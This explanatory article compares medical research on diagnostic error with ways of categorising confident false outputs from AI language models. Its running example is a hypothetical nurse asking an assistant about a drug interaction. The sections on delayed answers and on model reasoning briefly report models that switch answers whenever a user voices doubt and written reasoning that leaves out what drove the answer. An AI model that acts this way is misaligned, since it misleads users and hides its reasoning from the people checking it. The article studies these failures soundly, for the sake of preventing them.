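# What research on medical diagnostic error suggests about categorising confident false outputs from AI models

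## What are diagnostic errors and confident false outputs?

A diagnostic error is a diagnosis that a clinician missed, got wrong or reached too late, though medicine has several competing definitions. A confident false output is a false statement that an AI language model makes with no sign of uncertainty. In both cases, the error looks much like a correct answer to the person relying on it. Medical researchers have spent about two decades sorting diagnostic errors into types and causes, mainly to help prevent them. AI researchers and regulators are now developing categories for false model outputs and the incidents they cause, and they face many of the same choices.

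### How clinicians reach a diagnosis

*Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), a report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describes diagnosis as a cycle. A patient notices a problem and seeks care. The clinician takes a history, which covers the current complaint, past illnesses, family and social circumstances and medicines, then examines the patient, orders tests and perhaps consults a colleague, though the order varies. From these findings the clinician forms a working diagnosis, which may be one disease or a list of candidates (a "differential diagnosis"), and raises or lowers the probability of each candidate as information arrives. When only one or two remain, the clinician checks whether the leading candidate explains the signs and symptoms and makes sense for this patient. Finally, the clinician should tell the patient the diagnosis and how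 uncertain it is.

Diagnostic testing involves choosing the test, collecting and transporting the sample, analysing it, and reporting and interpreting the result. According to the committee, laboratory analysis is the least error-prone step, while the choice of test is a weak point because clinicians must select from thousands of tests. Even a test that works as designed can mislead. The committee cites clinicians who took a false positive HIV screening result in a low-risk patient as proof of infection. Suppose that one person in 10,000 in a low-risk group has HIV, and that the test wrongly flags one uninfected person in 10,000. About half of the positive results in that group will then be false.

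Clinicians can treat a patient without being certain of the diagnosis, as long as they have reduced uncertainty enough to choose the next step well. The patient's response to treatment then gives them new information, so a working diagnosis that changes on the third day may reflect good practice. This is one reason it is hard to say exactly when an error has occurred.

### How a language model produces an answer

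A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its behaviour depends on its parameters, billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. Most of that text comes from the web. Brunello (2026), in *Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, puts the training sets of common small open models at roughly 2 to 15 trillion tokens, compared with about 6 billion for all of Wikipedia. Nobody can check a training set that large for accuracy. The parameters also don't store facts as entries that an engineer could look up. Brunello writes that people still have to find out what a model has learned by asking it questions and checking the answers by hand.

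A user's question reaches the model as part of a prompt, which usually also contains the developer's instructions and the earlier conversation. Many products add documents retrieved by search, or results from tools such as a calculator or a database. The model then computes probabilities for the next token, a decoding procedure picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. Some decoding settings always pick the most probable token, while others pick at random in proportion to the probabilities. Random picking means the same question can produce different answers. It can also produce a wrong token early in an answer, which can make the rest wrong because the model continues with text that fits what it has already written, an effect researchers call snowballing.

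The probabilities describe how text is likely to continue. They are not estimates of whether a statement is true, although likely statements often are, since true statements on well-covered subjects tend to be common in the training text. The last stage is the interface, the screen where the user reads the answer. It may show links to sources, a standing warning, or only the text.

### Hallucination, confidence, taxonomy, incident

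"Hallucination" is the usual research term for false or unsupported model output, though authors define it differently. Brunello traces it to research on machine translation, where it meant fluent output that was disconnected from the source sentence. One common definition still reflects that origin, describing hallucination as text that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source the model was given. Under that definition, a true statement can count as a hallucination if the supplied document does not support it, regardless of how confidently it is worded. A confident false output must be both false and unhedged.

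Confidence here means how certain a clinician or model appears. Clinicians convey it through wording and manner, while models convey it only through wording. A model's token probabilities are separate from this. Most users never see them, and they may not match the tone of the answer.

A taxonomy sorts things into named categories by some rule. An incident is an event in which a system's output harmed someone or could have done so. A false output that nobody reads is not an incident, and a single false output can lead to several incidents. Patient safety has a similar vocabulary. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) distinguishes an adverse event, in which medical care causes unintended harm, from a near-miss, an error that harmed nobody or that someone caught in time. ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, opened its reporting network to AI errors in August 2026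 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*).

People sort errors for several purposes, such as counting them, assigning liability and explaining them to the public. Sorting them for prevention is stricter, because a category is useful only if its members respond to the same fix. Fever fails this test as a category of illness, since malaria, influenza and bacterial pneumonia all cause it but each needs a different drug. A doctor who recorded only "fever" would be correct in all three cases but wouldn't know what to prescribe. According to AHRQ, early attempts at a taxonomy of diagnostic error were controversial because experts struggled to make the categories specific and precise enough to be useful.

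### A constructed case

In a hypothetical case, a nurse on a hospital ward asks an AI assistant whether a patient can take two named drugs together. The assistant wrongly answers that the combination is safe, and it neither hedges nor suggests checking with a pharmacist.

### The scale of each problem

*Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023) estimates that missed and delayed diagnoses kill or permanently disable 795,000 people a year in the United States, with a plausible range of 598,000 to 1,023,000. Johns Hopkins Medicine, where many of the researchers work, divides the total into 371,000 deaths and 424,000 permanent disabilities.

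The researchers estimated the number of these patients from the 13.7 million new vascular events, infections and cancers each year. Earlier clinical studies and expert review suggested that an average of 4.4% of such patients suffer serious harm from a diagnostic error, which gives about 600,000 people. These three disease groups account for 75.8% of serious diagnostic harm in clinical studies, so the researchers divided by 0.758 to extend the estimate to all diseases.

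The figure is the best available for the whole country, but its disease counts date from 2012 to 2014, and it leaves out harm from overdiagnosis and unnecessary tests. More conservative assumptions brought the total down to 549,000. Although the national total is large, the chance of serious harm from misdiagnosis after any one health care visit is below 0.1%, according to CRICO's *Diagnostic Errors Linked to Nearly 800 000 Deaths or Cases*, a summary from a malpractice insurer.

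*AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) is a benchmark that measures false outputs on factual questions across fields such as law, health and software engineering. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on it, at 4%, and the next-best model has a rate of 11%. The rate is the share of wrong answers among responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals, rather than among all responses. When Gemini 4 Argon failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about 4% of the time and otherwise declined or answered in part.

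The choice of denominator matters. Suppose two models each answer 68 of 100 questions correctly, the highest accuracy on the benchmark, held by Claude Fable 5.1. Hallucination rates are calculated from the remaining 32 questions, so a model with a rate of 4% gives one or two false answers per 100 questions, while a model with a rate of 50% gives 16. A model that refused every question would have a perfect hallucination rate of 0%. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) therefore pairs the rate with a net score that rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and leaves refusals unpunished. None of these measures grades tone, so they only approximate the frequency of confident false outputs.

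Developers' own figures can change just as much depending on the method. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the first archived version of its announcement reported a hallucination rate of 4.2% for the model. Fortune (2026) found that within about three hours the figure was 2%, and the rate for the previous model had dropped from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI described the changes as fixes to make the numbers its best estimate of the models' performance, and it continued to revise the hallucination figure afterwards.

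The medical estimate and the benchmark rates are not comparable, because Newman-Toker and colleagues estimated the number of people harmed, while the benchmarks count wrong answers to test questions where no patient depended on the answer.

### Where the comparison is strong and where it is weak

Clinicians and language models both have to commit to answers on incomplete information and can state a wrong conclusion as fluently as a right one, so errors tend to surface late. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (Marx, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient who arrived with a fever, a racing pulse and a red, swollen leg with bloody blisters. The team diagnosed erysipelas, a skin infection, and started antibiotics. When the patient deteriorated overnight, the doctors suspected a blood clot in the lungs. By the next morning the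 patient was in emergency surgery for necrotising fasciitis, an infection that destroys tissue and spreads within hours.

According to AHRQ, most diagnostic errors are undetectable until after the fact. *Framing diagnostic error*, an epidemiological review, reports that agreement among several clinicians can obscure an error that comes to light only in retrospect or after a complaint. The nurse in the constructed case is in much the same position, since nothing in the assistant's answer marks it as false.

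The comparison weakens when investigators try to find out what went wrong. A clinic visit cannot be repeated, because the disease progresses and the clinician learns the outcome. They have to work from records instead, as Marx and colleagues did with 347 patients from five Swiss hospitals. Two physicians independently read each file in chronological order, starting with what the team knew at admission. The final count was 52 patients (15%) with at least one diagnostic error, 43 of whom came to some harm. On first reading, the two physicians agreed on an error in only 18 patients. They differed on 48 others, 32 of which were classed as errors after discussion with senior colleagues. Careful reviewers can therefore disagree about whether an error occurred, let alone what caused it. They also remain prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to see faults in a process once its bad outcome is known.

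With a model, by contrast, an investigator can ask the nurse's question a hundred times, then change one word, one document or one setting and see whether the answer changes. A single try can make a model look more reliable than it is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy prompts, grouped into families of four closely related ones. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently across a whole family, their scores fell to between 80.5% and 92.4%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored the 92.4% (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). Much of a drop that size is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time, and whose errors are independent, gets four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. The percentages would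 not carry over to questions about drugs, because 73% of the wrong answers involved reading images.

To rerun the nurse's exchange, the investigator also needs the same version of the model, the full prompt, the retrieved documents and the decoding settings. If neither the hospital nor the vendor kept any of these, the exchange is almost as hard to reconstruct as a consultation.

The other large difference is how many people one fault can affect. A doctor with a mistaken belief about two drugs endangers their own patients, while a model with the same fault can give the same false answer to every nurse who asks, in any hospital that uses it. Thousands of incidents may therefore have one cause, but a fix to the model also reaches all of those users. Switching to another company's product protects less reliably than it may seem, because Kelly and colleagues found easy prompts on which models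 from several providers failed alike.

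## What do missed, wrong and delayed mean, for a diagnosis and for a model's answer?

In *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005), Graber, Franklin and Gordon defined "missed", "wrong" and "delayed" diagnoses, and later researchers have built on or argued with their definitions. A diagnosis is delayed if the delay was unintentional and "sufficient information was available earlier", wrong if the clinician made another diagnosis before the correct one, and missed if nobody ever made a diagnosis. A reviewer decides this afterwards, using "more definitive information" such as a later scan, biopsy or autopsy.

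Only "delayed" depends on what the clinician could have known at the time. *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* (Zwaan and Singh, 2015) describes a patient with a cough and a temperature of 37.9°C whose doctor diagnoses influenza. Two days later the fever has risen to 38.9°C, and a second doctor orders a chest X-ray and finds pneumonia. Under a literal reading of the definition of "wrong", the first diagnosis was wrong because it came before the correct one. But if the patient had no sign of pneumonia on the first day, no doctor could have found it then.

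The three outcomes also overlap. The Swiss patient whose doctors diagnosed erysipelas before they found necrotising fasciitis had a wrong diagnosis, and also a delayed one if the signs on the first day were enough to diagnose the fasciitis. AHRQ points out that a missed diagnosis is discovered only when someone recognises the condition, which makes it hard to separate from a delayed one. Some researchers therefore keep "missed" for diseases found at autopsy. Two studies can easily classify the same patient differently.

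### Requiring a fault in the process

In *Diagnostic Error in Medicine*, Schiff, Hasan and colleagues (2009) count a missed, wrong or delayed diagnosis as an error only when a "mistake or failure in the diagnostic process" led to it. They divide that process into seven stages: the patient's access to care, the history, the physical examination, testing, assessment (weighing the possible diagnoses), referral and follow-up. A reviewer records the stage that broke down, then what went wrong in it. In testing, for example, the doctor may not have ordered the test, the laboratory may have mixed up two samples, or the result may never have reached the doctor.

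The researchers applied this scheme to 583 errors that American doctors described in a survey. Of these errors, 44% occurred in testing, 32% in assessment, and 10% each in history-taking and examination. The most common specific failure, at 19%, was not considering the right diagnosis or considering it too late. Two investigators independently classified 60 of the cases and agreed moderately on where the process had broken down (kappa 0.58, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The percentages cover only errors that doctors noticed, remembered and chose to report, and the investigators had no medical records to check them against.

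Hardeep Singh defines diagnostic error in terms of "missed opportunities". *Missed diagnostic opportunities and English general practice* (Cheraghi-Sohi, Singh and colleagues, 2015) sets out the definition's three conditions. First, someone could have done something different that would have led to the correct diagnosis earlier. Second, reviewers must find evidence of this at the time of the supposed error, because the diagnosis was still evolving. Third, the missed opportunity may lie with the clinician, the care team, the wider system or the patient, so an error is not necessarily a doctor's fault.

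Applying this definition takes judgement. Zwaan and Singh describe how a panel of 21 experts discussed the case of a 48-year-old woman who came to an emergency department with abdominal pain. Her doctor considered a bowel obstruction but agreed with her to try a constipation medicine first, to spare her the radiation and cost of a CT scan. She came back the next day, and a scan showed an obstruction caused by a hernia. Most of the panel would have called this a delayed diagnosis if the hernia had looked likely on the first day. If it had looked very unlikely, waiting could have been good practice. Hindsight bias will make the hernia seem more likely to reviewers than it looked at the time.

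Zwaan and Singh suggest two ways to make such judgements more consistent. Reviewers can rate the evidence for an error on a scale rather than answering yes or no. Researchers studying a single disease can set a rule in advance. For lung cancer, for example, they could count an error whenever nobody followed up a suspicious image within seven days.

### Process failure and label failure

David Newman-Toker, who later led the national estimate of diagnostic harm, tried to reconcile these definitions in 2014. The National Academies describe his model as separating diagnostic process failures, which are faults in the work-up, from label failures, in which the patient receives an incorrect diagnosis or none at all. A case can involve either failure, both or neither.

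A Dutch study by Zwaan, Thijs and colleagues (2012), *Relating Faults in Diagnostic Reasoning With Diagnostic Errors and Patient Harm*, examined the records of 247 hospital patients with breathlessness. A panel of experienced internists first agreed on the steps that a good work-up should include. Four of them then read the records and noted each fault that had contributed to a diagnostic error or could have done so. The table uses the study's data to count the patients in each of Newman-Toker's categories, treating late diagnoses as label failures.

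| Process | Diagnosis | Category | Patients in the study by Zwaan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | Missed, wrong or delayed | Preventable diagnostic error | 28 |
| Faulty | Correct and on time | Near miss | 135 |
| Sound | Missed, wrong or delayed | Unavoidable misdiagnosis | 6 |
| Sound | Correct and on time | Sound diagnosis | 78 |

In one near miss, doctors never recorded an electrocardiogram for a patient with an abnormal heart rate. The patient turned out not to have a rhythm disorder, so the omission did no harm. In one unavoidable misdiagnosis, doctors identified a rare lung inflammation a week late, although the reviewers found nothing wrong with the work-up.

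Of the 163 patients whose work-up had at least one fault, 17% had a diagnostic error, compared with 7% of the other 84. Even so, about five in six of the faulty work-ups were near misses, in which the patient still received the right diagnosis. A hospital that investigates only wrong diagnoses will therefore overlook most of its faulty work.

The number of near misses is less certain, because the reviewers chose a low threshold for recording a fault. When pairs of reviewers independently read 25 of the records, their agreement (kappa) was 0.51 on whether the diagnosis was correct but only 0.28 on whether the process had a fault. Both estimates are imprecise with so few records, but they suggest that reviewers find it harder to agree about the process than about the diagnosis.

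The error rate in this study depends on the definition of error. Graber and colleagues would count all 34 patients whose diagnosis was missed, wrong or delayed, which is 13.8% of the total. Schiff's definition requires a process failure, so it excludes the six unavoidable misdiagnoses and lowers the rate to 11.3%.

Whether a patient is harmed is a separate question from whether the process failed or the diagnosis was wrong. *How Can We Make Diagnosis Safer?* (Schiff and Leape, 2012) gives the example of a colonoscopy that perforates the bowel of a patient who was never meant to have one. The process failed and the patient was harmed, but nobody made a wrong diagnosis. In the Dutch study, 16 of the 28 harmed patients had a faulty work-up but a correct diagnosis. One of them received drugs that can damage the kidneys despite a blood test showing poor kidney function, and the decline in the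 patient's kidneys contributed to their death.

### Telling the patient

The National Academies committee reviewed these definitions in 2015 and wrote its own, which defines a diagnostic error as a failure to establish "an accurate and timely explanation of the patient's health problem(s)" or to communicate that explanation to the patient. The communication requirement was new. If a doctor correctly diagnoses cancer but the letter never reaches the patient, the committee counts this as an error, because the patient cannot act on a diagnosis they have not heard. For the same reason, *Framing diagnostic error* recommends dating a diagnosis from the day the patient receives it.

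Unlike Schiff and Singh, the committee does not require anyone to show that the process failed. It treats process failures that do not lead to an error as near misses and recommends studying them too.

This definition has become the field's main reference, but it leaves much to the reviewer's judgment. According to AHRQ, critics objected that "accurate" and "timely" have no set standard. The committee set no time limit because some diagnoses should take minutes and others reasonably take months. Failures to communicate a diagnosis are also hard to count, because medical records often don't show what the patient was told. The committee therefore suggests measuring communication separately from accuracy and timeliness, with patient surveys as one possible source.

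### Why overdiagnosis is usually kept apart

Overdiagnosis is the correct diagnosis of a condition that would never have caused symptoms or death. A slow-growing cancer found by screening is the usual example. Zwaan and Singh cite research suggesting that one in three breast cancers detected by population screening is overdiagnosed. The patient may have surgery or other treatment without benefit.

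The National Academies committee gives two reasons for not calling overdiagnosis an error. The diagnosis is accurate, since the patient does have the disease. It is also virtually impossible to identify overdiagnosis in an individual, because once doctors have treated a cancer, nobody can find out how it would have progressed untreated. Researchers detect overdiagnosis by comparing large groups of screened and unscreened people. A false positive, by contrast, is a wrong diagnosis, because the patient does not have the disease.

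The two problems are still linked in practice. Zwaan and Singh use coeliac disease, which doctors often fail to diagnose, as an example. Testing more patients with chronic diarrhoea would find more cases, but also expose more people with irritable bowel syndrome to tests and false positives. A hospital that measures only missed diagnoses could therefore appear to improve by testing everyone.

### The outcome categories applied to a model

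In the nurse's question about two drugs, the assistant's statement about whether they interact corresponds to the diagnostic label. The original case is a wrong answer because the assistant says a harmful combination is safe. Small changes to the case would make it an example of a missed or delayed answer instead.

In the **missed** case, the nurse pastes in a patient's medication list and asks for a review, and the assistant comments sensibly on several drugs but leaves out the dangerous interaction. Every sentence it wrote may be true, so the answer is strictly a confident false output only if it also states or clearly implies that the list contains no other problems, though the nurse could be misled either way.

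Omissions like this can cause severe harm in medical advice. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested AI systems on questions that primary-care doctors send to specialists, and classed each error as recommending something inappropriate or omitting something appropriate. Depending on the model, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm, and most of these errors were omissions. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) puts the share of severe errors that are omissions at more than 80%. *IatroBench* (2026), which was designed to measure clinical omissions, also found higher scores for harm from omission than for harm from bad advice in the six models it tested. A scheme that records only false statements would leave out most of the severe errors found in *First, do NOHARM*.

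The assistant's answer is **wrong** if it rules out a real interaction, as in the original case, or reports one that does not exist. The first mistake exposes the patient to the interaction, and the second may lead the nurse to withhold a drug the patient needs.

*Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions* (Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues, 2026) found many apparent false alarms. In September 2025, the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5, since superseded, the medication lists of 101 intensive-care patients and asked it to report only major or contraindicated interactions. They compared its 726 alerts with UpToDate, a drug-interaction checker that hospitals use. UpToDate listed no interaction for 349 of them, and for another 297 it advised monitoring the patient or taking no action. The remaining 80 alerts, or 11%, were for drug pairs it rated as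 serious. GPT-5 also failed to report 25 interactions that UpToDate placed in its second-highest category.

Some of the 349 alerts may have been correct, since the researchers used UpToDate as a point of comparison and not as a definitive standard. Still, other models show the same pattern. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a systematic review, found that models checking for drug interactions often caught most of the real ones but also raised many false alarms.

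The 297 alerts about lesser interactions look a little like overdiagnosis, because the interactions were real according to UpToDate. But GPT-5 presented them as serious, so its severity rating was wrong. A closer parallel would be an assistant that accurately described dozens of trivial interactions and made the important one hard to find. A pharmacist could check each of those warnings, whereas nobody can do that for an overdiagnosed cancer.

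One answer can also be both missed and wrong. *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models* (Blotske, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether three older, mostly small models could find the one interacting pair in each list of four to six drugs. The models chose the right pair in 69% to 80% of lists. Whenever a model named a different pair, it reported a false interaction and missed the real one.

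In the **delayed** case, the assistant first says that the drugs are safe, then describes the interaction after the nurse asks "Are you sure?" This case is clearer than that of the patient with influenza, because nothing about the drugs changed between the answers and the nurse supplied no new facts. If she had added that the patient's kidneys were failing, the later warning might have been a reasonable response to new information, and the first answer would not have been an error.

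One exchange isn't enough to show that the model had the information all along and failed to use it, because some models change their answers whenever a user expresses doubt. An investigator would also need to challenge the assistant about drug pairs that are safe. If it changes its answer just as often for those, its late warning is little evidence that it could have warned the nurse at the start.

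**Not communicated.** The assistant writes a correct warning, but the nurse never sees it. The hospital's software might cut off long answers, or hide the warning behind a link marked "more details". The model made no false statement, but the nurse may still give both drugs, as she might have after a wrong answer. An investigator who reads only the model's output will find nothing wrong, so the record also needs to show what appeared on the screen.

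### Right answers from faulty work

Newman-Toker's table can also apply to the assistant, once someone has decided what its process should be. The Dutch reviewers had an agreed list of steps for breathless patients, but no such list exists for the inner workings of a language model. Setting a standard for the whole product is easier. For example, a hospital could require the assistant to search a database of drug interactions before answering.

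If the assistant skips the search and calls a dangerous combination safe, that is a preventable error. If it skips the search but the drugs are safe, the nurse gets a correct answer from a faulty process, which is a near miss. If it searches a current database and accurately reports that no interaction is listed, but researchers discover one a year later, that is an unavoidable error. If it searches and accurately reports a correct entry, both the process and the answer are sound.

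The category can depend on whether the investigator examines the model alone or the whole product. If the database was out of date, the model's own process may have been sound, but the product's overall process was flawed because the vendor or the hospital should have updated the database.

A benchmark that scores only final answers cannot separate near misses from sound answers. Suppose a model faces 100 yes-or-no questions about drug pairs, reliably answers 80 correctly and guesses the other 20 at random. It will score about 90. The roughly ten wrong guesses and ten lucky ones have the same cause, but the score counts only the wrong ones as errors. Training can have the same problem. *Gazal-R1* (2025), which describes the development of a medical model, notes that rewarding only the final answer gives a correct guess the same credit as a correct argument. It cites an evaluation in which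 GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, diagnosed skin lesions correctly but did not recognise that two of them, photographed from different angles, were the same condition.

Repeating a question is one way to find lucky guesses. Blotske and colleagues ran each prompt nine times, and a random guess between two options would be right all nine times with a probability of 1 in 512. They also shuffled which letter stood for which option, so that a preference for "A" would not be mistaken for knowledge. Repetition works only if decoding is partly random, and it does not expose a consistent bias. A model that calls every combination safe will be right every time about the safe ones, so the investigator also has to include dangerous combinations.

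Another approach is to read the model's written reasoning. *Lightweight Language Models are Prone to Reasoning Errors* (2025) proposes checking responses whose final answer is correct for mistakes corrected without acknowledgement and for conclusions that the stated reasons do not support. This can reveal near misses that a score would not show, but the written reasoning may omit what determined the answer. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026), researchers planted misleading cues in medical questions. A bare assertion of an answer influenced the models more than fabricated evidence did, yet it was disclosed least often. Detecting that influence required access to a part of the output that most deployed systems do not show.

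Wrong answers can also look orderly. *From Small to Large* (2026) compared two models that gave equally fluent explanations but differed on a single anatomical fact. The models it tested typically went wrong in the same way, by reasoning confidently from one false premise to the conclusion. A reviewer who judged only the structure of the argument would call the process sound and the error unavoidable, when checking each premise would have led them to call it preventable.

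### One outcome, several causes

"Missed", "wrong" and "delayed" describe what the patient or user received, and each can have many causes. The doctors surveyed by Schiff and colleagues reported missed or delayed diagnoses of pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs) and cancer. For pulmonary embolism, 46% of the errors came from considering the diagnosis too late or not at all. For cancer, the most common failures were ordering a necessary test too late or not at all (15%) and misreading a scan or laboratory result (14%). Reminding doctors to consider cancer would do little to prevent a misread scan.

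A missed drug interaction is just as ambiguous. The interaction may have been absent from the model's training text, or the search may have returned the page for a different drug. The developer may have instructed the assistant to keep its answers short, or the nurse may have pasted in an incomplete list. An engineer reading an incident report that records only "missed interaction" would not know which of these to investigate.

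## How does medicine sort diagnostic errors by cause?

Graber, Franklin and Gordon, who defined missed, wrong and delayed diagnoses in 2005, also sorted diagnostic errors by cause. Their study, *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, divides causes into no-fault, system-related and cognitive. Researchers still use these categories, but many errors belong in more than one, and reviewers often disagree about what went wrong in a particular case.

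### The three groups

A no-fault error has a cause that neither the clinician nor the hospital could control. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory's *Diagnostic Error in Acute Care* (2010) gives as examples a disease with masked or unusual symptoms and a patient who deceives the doctor. In Zwaan and colleagues' Dutch study of breathless patients, doctors missed one patient's pancreatitis because it presented atypically, and the reviewers found no fault in the work-up. Which errors count as no-fault can change over time, since a new test can make a previously unavoidable error avoidable.

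System-related causes lie in the organisation or its tools. Graber and colleagues most often found inefficient processes and problems with policies, procedures, teamwork and communication. Two errors from the American survey by Schiff and colleagues would fit this category. In one, nursing staff mislabelled blood samples from two patients with the same name, which swapped their results and hid a case of kidney failure. In the other, a change of computer system left doctors without a biopsy report for a patient with lung cancer.

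Cognitive causes lie in the clinician's own knowledge or reasoning. UCSF CODEX's *The Role of Clinical Reasoning in Diagnostic Excellence*, a teaching guide from the University of California, San Francisco, divides them into four kinds:

- **Inadequate knowledge.** For *Diagnostic errors by medical students*, 88 students in Munich worked through eight cases each and got 304 of the 704 diagnoses wrong. One student saw a positive blood culture but could not remember which pathogen the staining indicated. The student diagnosed "infection", and the patient had tuberculosis.
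- **Faulty data gathering.** A doctor in the Dutch study did not ask a breathless patient about family history, and so did not learn that relatives had had breast cancer.
- **Faulty reasoning**, which Graber and colleagues call faulty synthesis. The clinician has the findings but weighs them badly. In Schiff's survey, a doctor took a patient's sudden breathlessness for a return of earlier pneumonia, despite a racing pulse and two to three days of immobility. The patient had a pulmonary embolism.
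- **Faulty verification.** The clinician does not check the diagnosis against later evidence. Schiff, Volodarskaya and colleagues (2022), in *Characteristics of Disease-Specific and Generic Diagnostic Pitfalls*, give the example of a shadow on a chest X-ray that persists through repeated courses of antibiotics without anyone suspecting lung cancer.

The best-known failure of verification is premature closure, in which a clinician reaches a diagnosis and stops considering reasonable alternatives. The Pennsylvania review describes a patient who went to an emergency department with abdominal pain and was diagnosed with a urinary tract infection before going home. The next day, doctors at another hospital found a ruptured appendix. An infection was a sensible first idea, so the supposed fault was to stop there without looking for evidence against it.

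### What Graber and colleagues found

The researchers collected 100 diagnostic errors involving internists, who specialise in adult medicine. They found the cases through autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis, hospital quality-assurance work and voluntary reports. They read the records and, where possible, interviewed the clinicians. Ninety of the errors injured the patient, and 33 of those patients died, so the sample leans towards serious cases.

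Seven of the 100 cases had only no-fault causes. In the other 93, the researchers identified 228 system-related factors and 320 cognitive ones, a total of 548 and an average of 5.9 per case. System factors contributed to 65 cases and cognitive factors to 74. Both kinds were present in 46 cases, system factors alone in 19, and cognitive factors alone in 28.

Premature closure was the most common single cause. Faulty or inadequate knowledge was uncommon, which still matters in the dispute over whether to address bias or missing knowledge.

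This overlap matters when designing a report form. Suppose a hospital's form allows only one cause per case, so reviewers must label each of the 46 mixed cases either "cognitive" or "system". If they always choose "cognitive", the hospital will count 74 cognitive errors and 19 system errors, and may conclude that better procedures could prevent fewer than a fifth of its errors. If they always choose "system", it will count 28 cognitive errors and 65 system errors. Either way, the form will leave out one of the causes in nearly half the cases.

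Researchers leave out the mixed cases too. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* (Alajaji, Saleh and colleagues, 2022) summarises Graber's results as 7% no-fault errors, 19% system errors and 28% cognitive errors. Those shares add up to only 54% because the summary omits the 46 cases with both system and cognitive causes.

Some studies assign each error to a single category. For *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology*, one investigator assigned each misdiagnosis to whichever of seven categories seemed "predominant". All seven were cognitive, ranging from an inadequate knowledge base to premature closure. This method is reasonable when doctors work through prepared cases on a computer, where no laboratory or colleague can contribute to the error, but it would not suit errors from a real ward.

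Allowing several causes per case solves this problem but creates a smaller one, because the number of factors depends on how finely the scheme divides the diagnostic process. Marx and colleagues let reviewers of Swiss hospital records select as many failures as they found, and counted an average of 6.7 per error. For the patient with necrotising fasciitis, they recorded that the team had misinterpreted an examination finding, weighed it poorly, given too much weight to a competing diagnosis, not considered the correct one and not recognised the urgency. These could be five descriptions of a single mistaken belief, that the patient had an ordinary skin infection, so a long list of factors doesn't necessarily mean that a hospital has as many separate problems to fix.

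### How system and cognitive causes interact

Schiff and colleagues also doubted that the two groups can be cleanly separated. In 31% of the errors in their survey, a second failure in the diagnostic process contributed to the outcome. Failures of testing and assessment were especially hard to tell apart. If a doctor never considers anaemia and so never orders a blood count, a reviewer could record the error under either category.

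One patient in the survey had appendicitis but could not give a clear history. The radiologist who read the CT scan specialised in ultrasound and lacked the skill to interpret it. The misreading was a cognitive error, and the hospital's assignment of the scan to an unqualified reader was a system failure. In another case, a doctor assumed that a patient's bleeding came from haemorrhoids and looked for no other explanation. The patient had colon cancer. The doctor who reported the case blamed high patient volume, but the researchers coded it as a failure to consider the diagnosis.

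That case suggests that working conditions can cause faulty reasoning. A doctor with many patients waiting has less time to think of alternatives, and one who takes over a patient at a shift change may accept a colleague's diagnosis without checking it. If working conditions contributed to an error, a reviewer who records only "premature closure" leaves out what led to it, and the hospital may retrain the doctor without changing the schedule.

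The experimental evidence for such links is mixed. Alajaji and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which time pressure made doctors' diagnoses less accurate, which researchers attributed to stress and to doctors considering fewer diagnoses. Their own three experiments tested interruptions, which emergency physicians face about ten times an hour. Doctors in training diagnosed written cases, and some had to break off partway through.

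In the first experiment, with 42 participants, the interruptions were puzzles and anagrams, and the doctors could reread the whole case afterwards. The second had 78 participants and was more realistic. The doctors had to answer questions from nurses, pharmacists and colleagues, and could not go back to the first part of the case. The third added time pressure for its 30 participants. Interruptions did not measurably reduce accuracy in any of the three experiments. The average scores with and without interruptions were 0.88 and 0.91 in the first experiment, 0.95 and 0.94 in the second, and 0.42 and 0.37 in the third.

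These experiments were small enough to miss a modest effect, and a written case is easier to resume than a consultation with a sick patient. Still, they give investigators reason not to assume that an interruption caused an error just because it came first. A pager going off shortly before a misdiagnosis is a plausible cause, but interruptions are so frequent on a busy ward that they also precede many correct diagnoses.

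### Why a record rarely shows the cause

In the Dutch study by Zwaan and colleagues, reviewers found 565 faults in the work-up of 163 patients but could not tell from the medical records why the faults had occurred. Zwaan therefore interviewed 48 of the 58 doctors in training involved.

The researchers sorted the explanations using psychologist James Reason's general scheme for human error. They illustrated it with a missing D-dimer, a blood test that helps to rule out clots. The test could be missing because of any of four types of error, and the gap in the record would look the same for each. The omission was a mistake if the doctor wrongly thought a clot was unlikely, and a violation if the doctor knew the test was needed but wanted to avoid the follow-up tests that a high result would require. It was a lapse if the doctor meant to order the test but forgot, and a slip if the doctor ticked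 the wrong box on the form.

Of the 476 faults the researchers could classify, 276 (58%) were mistakes, 64 were slips, 60 were lapses and 20 were violations. The other 56 were apparent omissions, where the doctor said they had done the step but not written it down. Most of the doctors therefore had not realised that they were doing anything wrong. A reminder to follow their plan would not have helped them, because the plan itself was the problem.

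Reason's categories, as used here, describe individual acts and do not cover system causes. One doctor did not ask whether a patient had symptoms of aspiration (food or fluid entering the airway), expecting the nurses to do so. The researchers classed this as a violation, but a reviewer using Graber's scheme might have recorded a communication problem. Another doctor relied on a sputum test that was inconclusive because ward staff had done it after the patient started antibiotics. The doctor had only just started working and did not know this. The researchers classed the error as a mistake, though it could equally point to poor supervision.

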